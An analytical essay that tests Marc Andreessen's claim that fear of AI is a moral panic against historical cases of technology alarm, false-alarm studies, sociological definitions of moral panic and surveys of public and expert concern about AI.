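# Marc Andreessen's claim that fear of AI is a moral panic

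## What Andreessen argued in 2023 and has said since

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer and venture capitalist. He co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of Netscape, at the University of Illinois, and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investment firm that backs AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argued that most public worry about AI is a moral panic, that earlier technologies set off similar panics, and that interested parties are using this one to get regulation that protects them. "Moral panic" is a term from sociology for a surge of public alarm about a group, a practice or a thing that is out of proportion to the real threat.

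Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, reported on the essay the day it appeared, 6 June 2023, and gave its length as nearly 7,000 words. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT half a year earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of several leading laboratories, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged a Senate subcommittee in May to regulate the technology.

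Andreessen gave his own reasons a few weeks later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. He told Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter, that the technology industry has a duty to explain itself. He was also frustrated that a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals. He said the freakout alone might have been fine, since people may hold whatever opinions they like, but he felt he had to respond to demands for new laws made in that mood.

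### The argument and its two concessions

Andreessen opens the essay with the benefits of AI. He writes that human intelligence built the modern world and improves nearly every outcome in a person's life, that AI will augment that intelligence, and that developing AI is therefore a moral obligation. If the benefits are this large, the fear in public debate needs explaining, and he explains it as a moral panic. The order matters because the benefits make the fear seem puzzling, though it is much less puzzling to a reader who thinks large benefits and large dangers can arrive together.

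Andreessen argues that every new technology that matters has sparked a moral panic, and he lists electric lighting, automobiles, radio and the internet as examples. He doesn't recount these episodes but refers readers to Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old newspaper clippings showing fear of technologies that were then new. He adds that the current panic about AI is not the first, and links to the project's article on Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who warned about thinking machines in the mid-twentieth century.

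He then argues that a panic is "by its very nature irrational" because it may start from a legitimate concern but inflates it until people find it harder to deal with the serious problems. He believes the public is now in a full-blown panic about AI, but supports this only with links to a couple of press articles, one of them a *New York Post* story about scientists who warn that a rogue AI could kill everyone. He gives no figures on how many people are alarmed, or how badly. He says various actors are using the panic to demand restrictions, and sorts them into sincere reformers and self-interested profiteers, the "Baptists" and "bootleggers" of an economic theory about how regulation comes about.

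Andreessen qualifies this argument in two places, which changes what he has to prove. He grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, often the same ones that brought great benefits, so a moral panic doesn't show that there is nothing to fear. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated a copy of the essay, remarked that Andreessen gives a long list of successes but no list of the harmful technologies.

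The concession matters because, if every important technology sets off a panic, dangerous technologies do so as reliably as harmless ones. Alarm is then equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so observing it shouldn't change the odds we assign to danger. The historical pattern is a reason not to treat public fear as evidence that AI is dangerous, but it doesn't support the conclusion that AI is safe.

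After the passage on Baptists and bootleggers, Andreessen also concedes that identifying the actors and impugning their motives is not enough, and that both groups' arguments should be considered on their merits. He only partly does this. He objects that people who fear extinction from AI offer no testable hypothesis, which is an argument on the merits, but then says he will question their motives after all. He suggests that some of the people building AI confess guilt to claim importance, that professional safety researchers earn their living as "doomers", and that the AI-risk movement has become an apocalyptic cult.

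Still, his rule is the right one for judging whether something is a moral panic, because nobody can say that the public is too worried without some idea of how worried it should be. His claim that there is a moral panic about AI therefore depends on his discussion of the risks themselves, which fills most of the essay.

### The risks he rejects and the ones he accepts

In the full text on the a16z website, Andreessen discusses five risks and rejects four. He considers the idea that AI will kill everyone a category error, because a machine doesn't want anything. He worries less about AI ruining society through hate speech and misinformation than about the measures meant to prevent this. He accepts that every country bans some content, but predicts that any system for restricting what AI may produce will grow into broad censorship.

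Andreessen attributes the fear that AI will destroy jobs to the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work which either people or machines must do. He argues that technology lets businesses make more with less, so prices fall and buyers have money left to spend on other things, which creates new products, industries and jobs. Wages also rise, he says, because employers compete for workers whom technology has made more productive. He concludes that technology does not destroy jobs "and never will". He also rejects the fear that AI's owners will take all the wealth, because he thinks owners earn most by selling to the largest possible market. He points to the free chatbots that Microsoft and Google were already offering in 2023.

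The one risk Andreessen accepts is misuse, and he has no doubt that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile states to cause harm. He rejects a ban because AI consists of mathematics and code that anyone can learn, and because enforcing one would require totalitarian control over the world's computers. He would instead rely on existing criminal law, which already covers hacking, theft and making bioweapons, and use AI to defend against the same threats.

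Andreessen thinks a greater danger than any of these is that China, rather than the United States and its allies, will achieve global dominance in AI. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool of authoritarian population control and intends to spread it abroad. In response, he wants the West to develop and adopt AI as fast as it can.

So the charge of panic is narrower than the essay's opening suggests. Near the end, Andreessen lists the "ungrounded panics": killer AI, "harmful" AI, job-destroying AI and inequality-generating AI. The list does not include China or terrorists who use AI. By his account, someone who fears that a chatbot might help a terrorist make a pathogen is worried about a real danger, though they may favour a bad remedy. His own programme also rests on an alarming forecast about China, and he sets out no test for it of the kind he demands from people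 who fear extinction.

### Pessimists Archive

Andreessen relies entirely on Pessimists Archive for his historical case, so the project's purpose matters. It says it aims to archive and teach people about "the history of technophobia and moral panics". It was founded on the belief that looking back at fear of old things is the best antidote to fear of new ones. It hopes this will keep debates about emerging technology free of moral panic and "incumbent protectionism", meaning rules that shelter established companies from newcomers. Andreessen's essay joins the same two ideas. The organisations that support the project do so, in its words, "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress".

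Andreessen cites Pessimists Archive as his evidence, and its newsletter reprints his praise alongside other endorsements, including those of the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Andrew Ng. In his endorsement, Ng wonders whether today's statements about human extinction will one day appear on the site.

The clippings are still good evidence that people feared things which now seem harmless. But a collection built to show needless fear cannot show how often fear was needless, because it would tend to leave out the warnings that came true. In his notes on Andreessen, Jacobs asked whether anyone has ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. Andreessen could fairly reply that he only needs to show that panic recurs, which the clippings do. That reply supports the modest version of his claim, that alarm is a poor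 guide to danger.

### What he has said since

In the Stratechery interview, Andreessen was already using "panic" much more broadly than in the essay. Asked about the mood around AI, he compared it to the Communist Revolution in Russia, the rise of Nazism, Joan of Arc and the burning of witches, none of which was a fear of a machine. "Panic" here means any episode in which collective emotion overwhelms judgment, and that includes movements whose danger people underrated at the time. He also said one sign of the current panic was that the people "freaking out" had never tried to make the positive case for AI. That is hard to reconcile with his account, later in the conversation, that the movement began with the idea of the singularity, a moment when computers outstrip human intelligence and bring about utopia, and only afterwards turned dark.

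Thompson also applied Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis to Andreessen himself, asking what would change his mind. Andreessen answered that AI systems already exist and asked whether they were seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth. He did name something observable, but it concerned the systems of 2023, while the warnings were mostly about more capable successors.

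He has not withdrawn the claim. In January 2026 a podcast feed re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation with a partner at his firm, recorded just after the essay, in which he calls fears of existential catastrophe misplaced. In new interviews that month, he used the word "panic" differently. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook*, a question-and-answer session, he treats AI as the largest technological shift of his career and says that Americans sound totally panicked about AI when polled but use it anyway. In 2023 he had mainly accused activists, experts and executives of panic, and he now includes voters. The contrast between polls and behavior proves less than he wants, since people can use a product every day and still think it needs stricter rules, as most drivers of cars do.

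In Rachitsky's interview *Marc Andreessen* (2026), dated 29 January, Andreessen told the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky that without AI "we'd be in a panic right now" about the economy, given fifty years of slow technological change and declining population growth. He said that AI and robots are arriving just when they are needed, and that the remaining human workers will command a premium. His 2023 essay relied on new demand to create new work, whereas this argument relies on a shortage of workers. He also treats the hypothetical panic as a sensible response to the figures, although the essay used the word for an irrational fear. On The a16z Show he called the idea of labour displacement "100% incorrect". He also estimated there that close to 99% of AI's economic value will go to the people who use it, which adds a figure to his earlier answer about inequality.

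Andreessen's argument had shifted by April 2026. In a podcast that a16z published as *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he says that utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because eight billion people make for a messy reality. He now faults the doomers for misjudging how fast change will come. He had already told Thompson in 2023 that he distrusted apocalyptic and utopian visions equally. Latent Space published the same conversation as *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser* (2026), with a full title that ends in "This Time Is Different", the phrase he mocked in the essay when people said it about jobs. In 2026 he applied it to the boom-and-bust cycles of AI research, not to the dangers of AI. Even so, he now accepts that a long historical pattern can break when the technology changes enough, and people who fear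 AI say the same about the pattern of false alarms.

By the middle of 2026, Andreessen's firm was describing his views in gentler language. It summarised *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026) as a case for AI's "overwhelmingly positive" long-term effect despite growing public fear of automation and surveillance. *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026) traces common fears to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity. Misunderstanding is a milder charge than hysteria, but the wording comes from the firm's episode notes, so it is weak evidence that Andreessen has changed his mind.

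Andreessen now advises the US president as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, an interview by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the firm's account of that interview (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, and regulation is prominent among them. He still complains about regulation but has mostly stopped talking about hysteria.

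### Three claims to test

Andreessen's case contains three claims that can be judged separately. The first is that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet were met with alarm out of proportion to what followed. Old newspapers can show whether people were alarmed, but only the later record of each technology can show whether the alarm was excessive. The second is that today's alarm about AI is a moral panic, meaning that it exceeds the danger. Testing this requires a workable definition of moral panic, evidence of what the public and experts actually fear, and some estimate of the danger. The third is about who profits, and the evidence for it lies in lobbying, spending and the positions companies take on actual bills.

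Even if people's fears about radio were foolish, their fears about AI could be right. A well-founded warning could also serve a company that wants fewer competitors. Andreessen agrees with this second point, writing that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right".

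## What happened with electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet

Andreessen says the panics over his four examples convinced people that the new technology would "destroy the world, or society, or both". The best-documented alarms about electric lighting and cars in the United States were more modest. People feared for those who walked or worked in the street, some of whom were already being killed.

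### Electric lighting

Some nineteenth-century fears of electricity were groundless. Shells and Pebbles' *Wired Fears* (2024) discusses Padron Cipolla, a fictional villager who thinks the telegraph causes drought. It also covers New York's "wire panic", which had better grounds. During the 1880s companies strung high-voltage wires above the streets to feed arc lamps, and maintained them poorly. A letter from Harold P. Brown to the *New York Post* names three people killed in under a month, one of them a boy who had touched a straggling telegraph wire. In October 1889 a lineman died in the wires above a lunchtime crowd. Three days later, according to *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004), the mayor had the high-voltage arc lights shut off, which left much of Manhattan dark.

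Thomas Edison, whose company sold low-voltage direct current, used the deaths to attack his competitors. Edison (1889), in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, put the number killed at nearly one hundred, most of them electrical and telegraph workers. He wanted to prohibit alternating current and warned that burying the wires would increase the danger. He also asked for legal limits on voltage, with inspectors to enforce them, as there were for steam boilers. The president of the city's Board of Health agreed on that point, according to the New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It*.

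According to an interview republished by Pocket, New York soon required companies to put alternating-current lines underground. The first National Electrical Code followed in 1897, and alternating current became the standard supply. The wires had been killing people, as New Yorkers said, but Edison was wrong to think the remedy was to ban alternating current.

### Cars

Cars are Andreessen's weakest example. Norton (2007) estimates in *Street Rivals* that traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times the toll of the decade before. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Half of the pedestrians killed in cities were children under 16, according to *The Modern Moloch*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode that includes an interview with Norton.

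Alarm about cars was widespread. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* shows that judges, juries, police and most newspapers sided with pedestrians. In 1923 the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* called a driver's plea of unavoidable accident "the perjury of a murderer", a line that the University of Virginia quotes from Norton's book *Fighting Traffic*. That year 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for devices that would cut a car's engine at 25 miles per hour. The local car trade campaigned hard against the plan, and voters rejected it by seven to one. Motoring groups then promoted the word "jaywalker" to shift the blame onto pedestrians.

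The Economist's *Pessimism v progress* puts the American road death rate at around 240 per billion miles travelled in the 1920s. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives 11 per billion for 2025, a fall of about 95%. Americans now drive so much more that the number of deaths in 2025, 36,640, was still about double that of 1923. The Economist credits airbags and other safety features for the lower rate. It defends technological optimism but calls public backlash a necessary step, because it leads to measures such as seat belts and traffic rules.

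### Radio

The fears about radio and children come closest to what Andreessen means by a moral panic. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben (2020) retells this case in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* and remarks that many parents today would welcome a child who listened to radio plays.

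The most famous radio panic probably never happened on the scale people remember. On 30 October 1938 CBS broadcast Orson Welles's *The War of the Worlds*, staged partly as news bulletins about a Martian invasion, and newspapers reported mass terror. Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist, later estimated that about 1.2 million listeners had been frightened. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in *Slate* in 2013 that newspapers had inflated the story because they were losing advertising to radio. They also argued that the survey behind Cantril's figure was conducted weeks after the publicity. A ratings service that telephoned 5,000 households that night found only 2% listening to the programme.

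In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill Tutsi. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive the station with villages that could not. He treated much of the difference in reception as accidental, because it depended on whether hills blocked the signal and not on local politics. He measured participation in the violence by the number of people prosecuted for it, and attributed about 10% of participation, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts. The estimate is reliable only if, after he adjusted for other geographical differences, the terrain affected the killing only through radio reception.

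Preston's worry about crime serials has little to do with this. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a 2023 psychology paper, mentions a closer match in its introduction, an older fear that radio would create a single mass culture with no dissenting opinions.

### The internet

In July 1995 *Time* magazine ran a cover story on "cyberporn". It relied on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, who reported that 83.5% of the pictures in certain Usenet discussion groups were pornographic. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University objected that the figure covered only groups set up for sharing images. Pornographic image files made up about 3% of all Usenet messages.

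In February 1996, Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the law in 1997 because it also restricted what adults could say to one another.

Although the statistic was misleading and the remedy unconstitutional, the underlying worry had some basis. Orben lists child exploitation among the early fears. In 2023 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, received more than 36 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation online, though many concerned the same images. Companies now check uploads against databases of known abuse images, which limits the problem but hasn't ended it.

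### Why the alarms keep coming

Orben, a psychologist, explains the repetition with a four-stage cycle:

1. People come to believe that a new technology is an unstoppable force that changes everyone in the same way, and they connect it to some social trend that already worries them.
2. Politicians gain attention by opposing the technology, but leave scientists to find the solution.
3. Scientists have no general theory of how such technologies affect people, so they begin again with the crude question of whether radio, comics or smartphones harm children.
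4. Good answers take so long that a newer technology arrives first, and public concern moves on to it.

This supports Andreessen's observation that alarm recurs, with two limits. Orben writes about children's leisure, so her cycle covers radio serials and social media but not electrocuted linemen or pedestrians killed by cars. She also doesn't argue that the worries are baseless. In her account, research rarely settles them, and society turns to the next technology. If that is right, the fact that people have stopped worrying about something is poor evidence that it was harmless. Orben worries that by the time researchers understand a technology, it is too entrenched to change easily. But she rejects a strict precautionary approach because she thinks it could block useful inventions.

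The 2023 psychology paper offers a simpler explanation for part of the pattern: people with personal experience of a technology are less inclined to believe it corrupts the young. Each generation would then worry about technologies that arrived after its childhood.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about distraction, says in *On Thomas Edison, Technophobia, and Social Media Criticism* that electricity and other technologies of its time met less resistance than popular accounts imply. He also separates fear of technology from criticism by people who know it well. When Edison attacked alternating current, for example, nobody thought he was against electricity. In *The Myth of Technophobia*, Newport (2019) complains that commentators use Plato's story about a king who distrusted writing against critics of technology.

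Newport's argument fits *The War of the Worlds*, since newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, but it doesn't fit the Cincinnati petition, which tens of thousands of people signed. Newport's distinction is more useful for the AI debate, where some of the loudest warnings come from people who built the systems. But Edison was an expert critic too, and he was wrong about the remedy and had a product to sell.

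### From old fears to AI

Jason Feifer, who hosted the Pessimists Archive podcast, spent years reading old warnings with a collaborator. In *Why do we keep panicking over tech?*, Feifer (2018) writes that they concluded that people can't foresee the long-term effects of an innovation, and that these are "almost never as bad as predicted". He allows that current fears may turn out to be justified.

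His material was writing about "dozens of innovations now taken for granted", so it has the same gap as the clippings. It leaves out technologies such as leaded petrol and asbestos insulation, because people take a technology for granted only once it has proved safe enough to keep or somebody has made it so. Cars did stay, but Feifer's example of a 1920s critic is a Princeton dean who thought Sunday drives were eroding morals. Feifer doesn't mention the parents of children whom drivers had killed.

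Andreessen needs a base rate, meaning how often warnings about technologies prove right. Forty foolish newspaper clippings don't show that rate, because newspapers might have printed fifty warnings in all or five thousand, which is why Alan Jacobs's question about the missing correct predictions matters so much. Newport makes the same point. He argues that some technologies frightened people and turned out harmless, but that we could conclude the latest one is harmless only if this were true of all of them. His counterexamples are nuclear weapons, unregulated industrial food production and television.

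Few people would defend the argument in that bare form, so the psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to find a better one in 2024 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to a social media thread arguing that people once feared coffee, coffee was fine, and AI will therefore be fine too. He considered whether the thread meant that most technologies don't go wrong, but people argue the same way about overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. He also considered whether it meant that the world has never ended, but many of the mocked predictions were of mass death, not extinction, and mass death has often happened.

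Alexander then considers whether the coffee story could be a reminder that confident people may be wrong. He admits he likes a similar argument from his own side, about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. But a single case refutes only people who claim complete certainty, and few do.

In the version of the argument that Alexander takes most seriously, coffee is a reminder of all the panics that came to nothing, and the rule of thumb is to assume that fear of AI is another. To use the rule, he says, you would have to show that needless panics outnumber missed warnings, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol. He thinks nobody has done this and that it may be impossible. A single example could shift opinion slightly if someone had picked it at random from all past worries, but hardly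 at all if they went looking for it. In a footnote, he adds that even the coffee story is wrong, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did organise in them.

*How (Not) to Learn From the History of Technology*, a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, asks people who dismiss worries about technology by pointing to past ones which concerns they would accept as legitimate. Andreessen could name misuse of AI and Chinese dominance in it, but his reasons for fearing them have nothing to do with electric lighting or radio.

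### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Checking old warnings against later evidence is better than relying on clippings. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner did this for 88 health and environmental cases that other writers had called false alarms. Most of the cases came from a few authors who think governments over-regulate.

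Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose it. They took that phrase from a scale used by climate scientists, on which it begins at 67%. They looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national ones, and at individual studies where neither existed.

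| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm that was never regulated | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Fixing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
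| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

The false alarms were not hysterical. In 1976 a new flu strain infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and expert advisers unanimously backed mass vaccination. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among the vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what people knew at the time.

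The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of precautionary regulation, attacked the definition in an article on Cambridge Network. Under that definition, a baseless scare spread by campaigners can never count as false if regulators ignore it. The group's best example is the MMR vaccine, although it wrongly says the authors list this case as undecided. Frightened parents refused the vaccine even though no government restricted it, so a scare can do harm without leading to regulation. The group also objected that the authors themselves judged what deserved "high confidence".

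That objection is sound, and it matters here because Andreessen complains about public fear as well as about laws. But even if all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the number of false alarms would rise only from 4 to 15, well short of the 28 real risks. The 32 undecided cases could matter more. One of them is mobile phones, and a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found in 2024 that they probably do not raise the risk of brain cancer, so that case now looks more like a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

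The study shows that people who call something a false alarm are often mistaken. It doesn't show what share of all warnings prove false, because its 88 cases weren't a random sample. The study also concludes that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but the agency's own case studies were a collection of missed warnings. The agency's editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. The collection is therefore a biased sample, as Pessimists Archive is, but in the opposite direction.

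### Norbert Wiener's warnings

The Archive's article on Norbert Wiener covers early warnings about thinking machines. In 1949 Wiener drafted an essay for the *New York Times* warning that machines would do what people asked for, not what they ought to have asked for. He predicted factories with almost no employees and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". In a 1959 lecture, published in 1960, he argued that a machine could not be both completely obedient and completely intelligent, so capable machines might come to dominate their makers. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied that a machine "does not possess a will". Andreessen makes much the same argument when he says that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will.

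The Pessimists Archive article concludes that Wiener's prophecies "didn't come true". A reader commented beneath it that Wiener's generation had underestimated how hard such machines would be to build, and that nobody had been close to building one until now. This is a good defense of Wiener's warning about control, because he said the danger would grow if machines operated at higher and higher levels, and the computers of 1960 could do very little. Decades without a disaster are therefore almost no evidence of what more capable systems would do.

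Wiener's prediction about jobs held up less well. Manufacturers automated their factories over the following decades, but the lasting mass unemployment he predicted did not follow. He also did not say when machines would become hard to control, or how capable they would have to be, so no amount of safe experience with weaker computers could have proved him wrong. Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis therefore applies to Wiener as well.

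## Whether worry about AI fits the definition of a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea of a moral panic while studying Britain's reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two groups of teenagers who clashed at seaside resorts in the 1960s. A newspaper editor called the clashes "without parallel in English history", but *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972) noted that the public had more or less forgotten both groups a few years later. In the typical sequence Cohen describes, a group or condition comes to look like a threat to society's values, and the mass media present it in stereotypes. Editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, while experts offer diagnoses and remedies. Cohen called the people condemned in this way "folk devils". The trouble then fades or gets worse, sometimes leaving new laws behind.

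Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into five criteria in 1994. The sociologist David Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, summarises them:

- Concern: some conduct or event makes people anxious.
- Hostility: people blame identifiable culprits, the folk devils.
- Consensus: the reaction is broad and fairly unified.
- Disproportion: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat it poses.
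- Volatility: the alarm comes on suddenly and can vanish as fast.

Garland thinks this list omits what makes the panic moral, which is that people examine their own morals and treat the problem as a symptom of a wider decline.

Andreessen says a moral panic is irrational by nature. But Cohen writes, in the introduction to the 2002 third edition of his book, that the label does not mean the problem is imaginary or the reaction hysterical, and he calls the word "panic" unfortunate because it suggests both. He says the label does imply that people have exaggerated either the problem itself or its importance compared with more serious ones.

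### Applying the criteria

There is clear evidence of concern about AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in June 2025, though being more concerned than excited is far from panic. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists more recent signs of concern, including protests in India, Britain and France, students who booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies, and local bans on building data centres.

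There is hostility too, and a few activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam. But AI companies make poor folk devils. Cohen says a successful moral panic needs a soft target with little power. He uses this to explain why the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager in London, never produced a full moral panic, even though an official inquiry condemned the police as institutionally racist. The police could deny or play down the charge, and friendly newspapers helped them. AI companies, with billions of dollars and access to presidents, are in at least as strong a position.

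The evidence for consensus is weaker. Half the public may be uneasy about AI, but for different reasons. Luccioni and LaCroix describe protest posters that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Specialists also disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, because AI systems that improve AI could speed up their own development. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories. Garland argues that unified moral panics have become rare. He sees more "culture wars", in which the accused group has allies and answers back, and the argument over AI looks more like a culture war.

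Of the criteria for a moral panic, volatility fits worry about AI the least. Pew's figure jumped in 2023, as one would expect at the start of a panic, but then hardly moved for two years. Cohen calls a "permanent moral panic" a contradiction in terms, because panics subside on their own. Andreessen could reply that this one hasn't ended yet, or that it is a series of shorter panics, which Garland allows for in the case of drugs.

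Fear of AI may also not be a moral fear. Garland separates moral panics, which concern threats to a group's moral code, from fear of material hazards such as nuclear accidents and global warming. Cohen likewise does not count the alarm over "mad cow disease" as a moral panic. By that standard, fear that AI will kill people or help someone make a pathogen is fear of a material hazard. Neither sociologist thinks the line is firm, because arguments about risk often turn into arguments about who is to blame.

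The hunt for hidden AI writing fits Cohen's model better. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, amateur detectives accuse authors of using chatbots, and some of the accused have lost book deals or jobs. The accusations fall disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors, and early studies of detection software found it biased against non-native English speakers. The people accused have little power, and they are accused of a moral failing, often on poor evidence. Andreessen doesn't discuss anything like this, and it has little to do with the fears he wants to discredit.

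### How the label can hide a danger

Garland points out that outsiders usually apply the term "moral panic", and that they use it to call the reaction ill-judged. In the 1970s many criminologists used it to dismiss claims that crime was rising. Recorded crime kept rising, and by the end of the decade some left-wing criminologists had changed their minds, including Jock Young, who may have been the first writer to use the phrase in print.

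Garland's most telling example is Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics and planned another to debunk the fear of child pornography on the internet. His research convinced him that there was a great deal of such material online and that the public was paying too little attention to it. He had expected this fear to be exaggerated because the earlier ones he studied were. Readers who accept Andreessen's argument from past fears of electric lighting and radio risk making the same mistake about AI.

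Cohen later wrote at length about the opposite failure, which he called denial. He says societies ignore massacres and torture, and he would like to encourage "something like moral panics" about them. He wants sociologists to expose both over-reaction and under-reaction, which requires some way to compare a reaction with the problem that prompted it. If about 200 people a year win asylum with false claims, he says, it is an exaggeration to say that bogus asylum seekers are flooding the country.

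The example of asylum seekers works because officials can count them. Human extinction from AI is a possible future event, so there is nothing to count, and Garland warns that disputes about proportion are hard to settle when a threat is only potential. He adds that critics who call a reaction excessive rarely say what a proportionate one would be.

### The "inverted" panic

Luccioni and LaCroix, whose paper appeared in November 2026, agree with Andreessen that there is a moral panic about AI, but they are harsh critics of the AI industry and think it is stirring up the panic. In Cohen's model, respectable outsiders condemn a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the main alarmists about AI are the chief executives, scientists and investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that the folk devil is an imaginary, superhuman version of the companies' own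 products. They call this an inversion of the classical moral panic.

They think the alarm is good for business. A company that says its technology could destroy civilisation implies that the technology is immensely powerful and therefore valuable. The same companies ask for capital, energy and looser environmental rules to build it before China does. The public, meanwhile, argues about runaway machines instead of electricity, water, working conditions or copyright. The vague term "AI" helps because it covers everything from chatbots to small climate models and makes them sound like a single agent with a will of its own. Protesters who denounce "AI" as a whole unintentionally reinforce that impression.

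This explains why people would spread fear of what they sell, which Cohen's model does not. But it doesn't show that the fear is exaggerated. Luccioni and LaCroix treat superintelligence as speculation and don't estimate the danger, so they assume that the fear is out of proportion to it, as it must be to count as a moral panic. They also treat much of the protest against data centres as a reaction to real harm, so they count only part of the public's worry as panic.

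Not all the warnings come from people with a product to promote. Norbert Wiener gave his decades before today's AI companies existed. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some recent estimates from researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's estimate can't simply be an advertisement for his former employers, and an estimate of 70% is unlikely to attract customers. Company leaders may have other reasons to sound the alarm, depending on what they lobby for.

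### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Andreessen says the panic makes it harder to confront serious concerns. Luccioni and LaCroix similarly say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Researchers can test this claim, which Andreessen shares with his critics on the left.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less worried about AI's present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as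 bias. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

The result is evidence against the idea that one fear displaces another in people's minds. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, which have limited time, and newspapers, which have limited space. A few headlines are also little exposure compared with years of coverage. Still, Andreessen offers no evidence for his version of the claim, and these experiments are the most direct test of it.

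### How large the danger is

Whether worry about AI is a moral panic therefore depends on whether it is out of proportion to the danger. If humanity faces a 5% chance of extinction from AI, the expected loss is 400 million lives out of eight billion, and public alarm in 2026 is arguably too mild. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and much of the alarm is excessive. We can't work out the chance from a list of old alarms about other machines.

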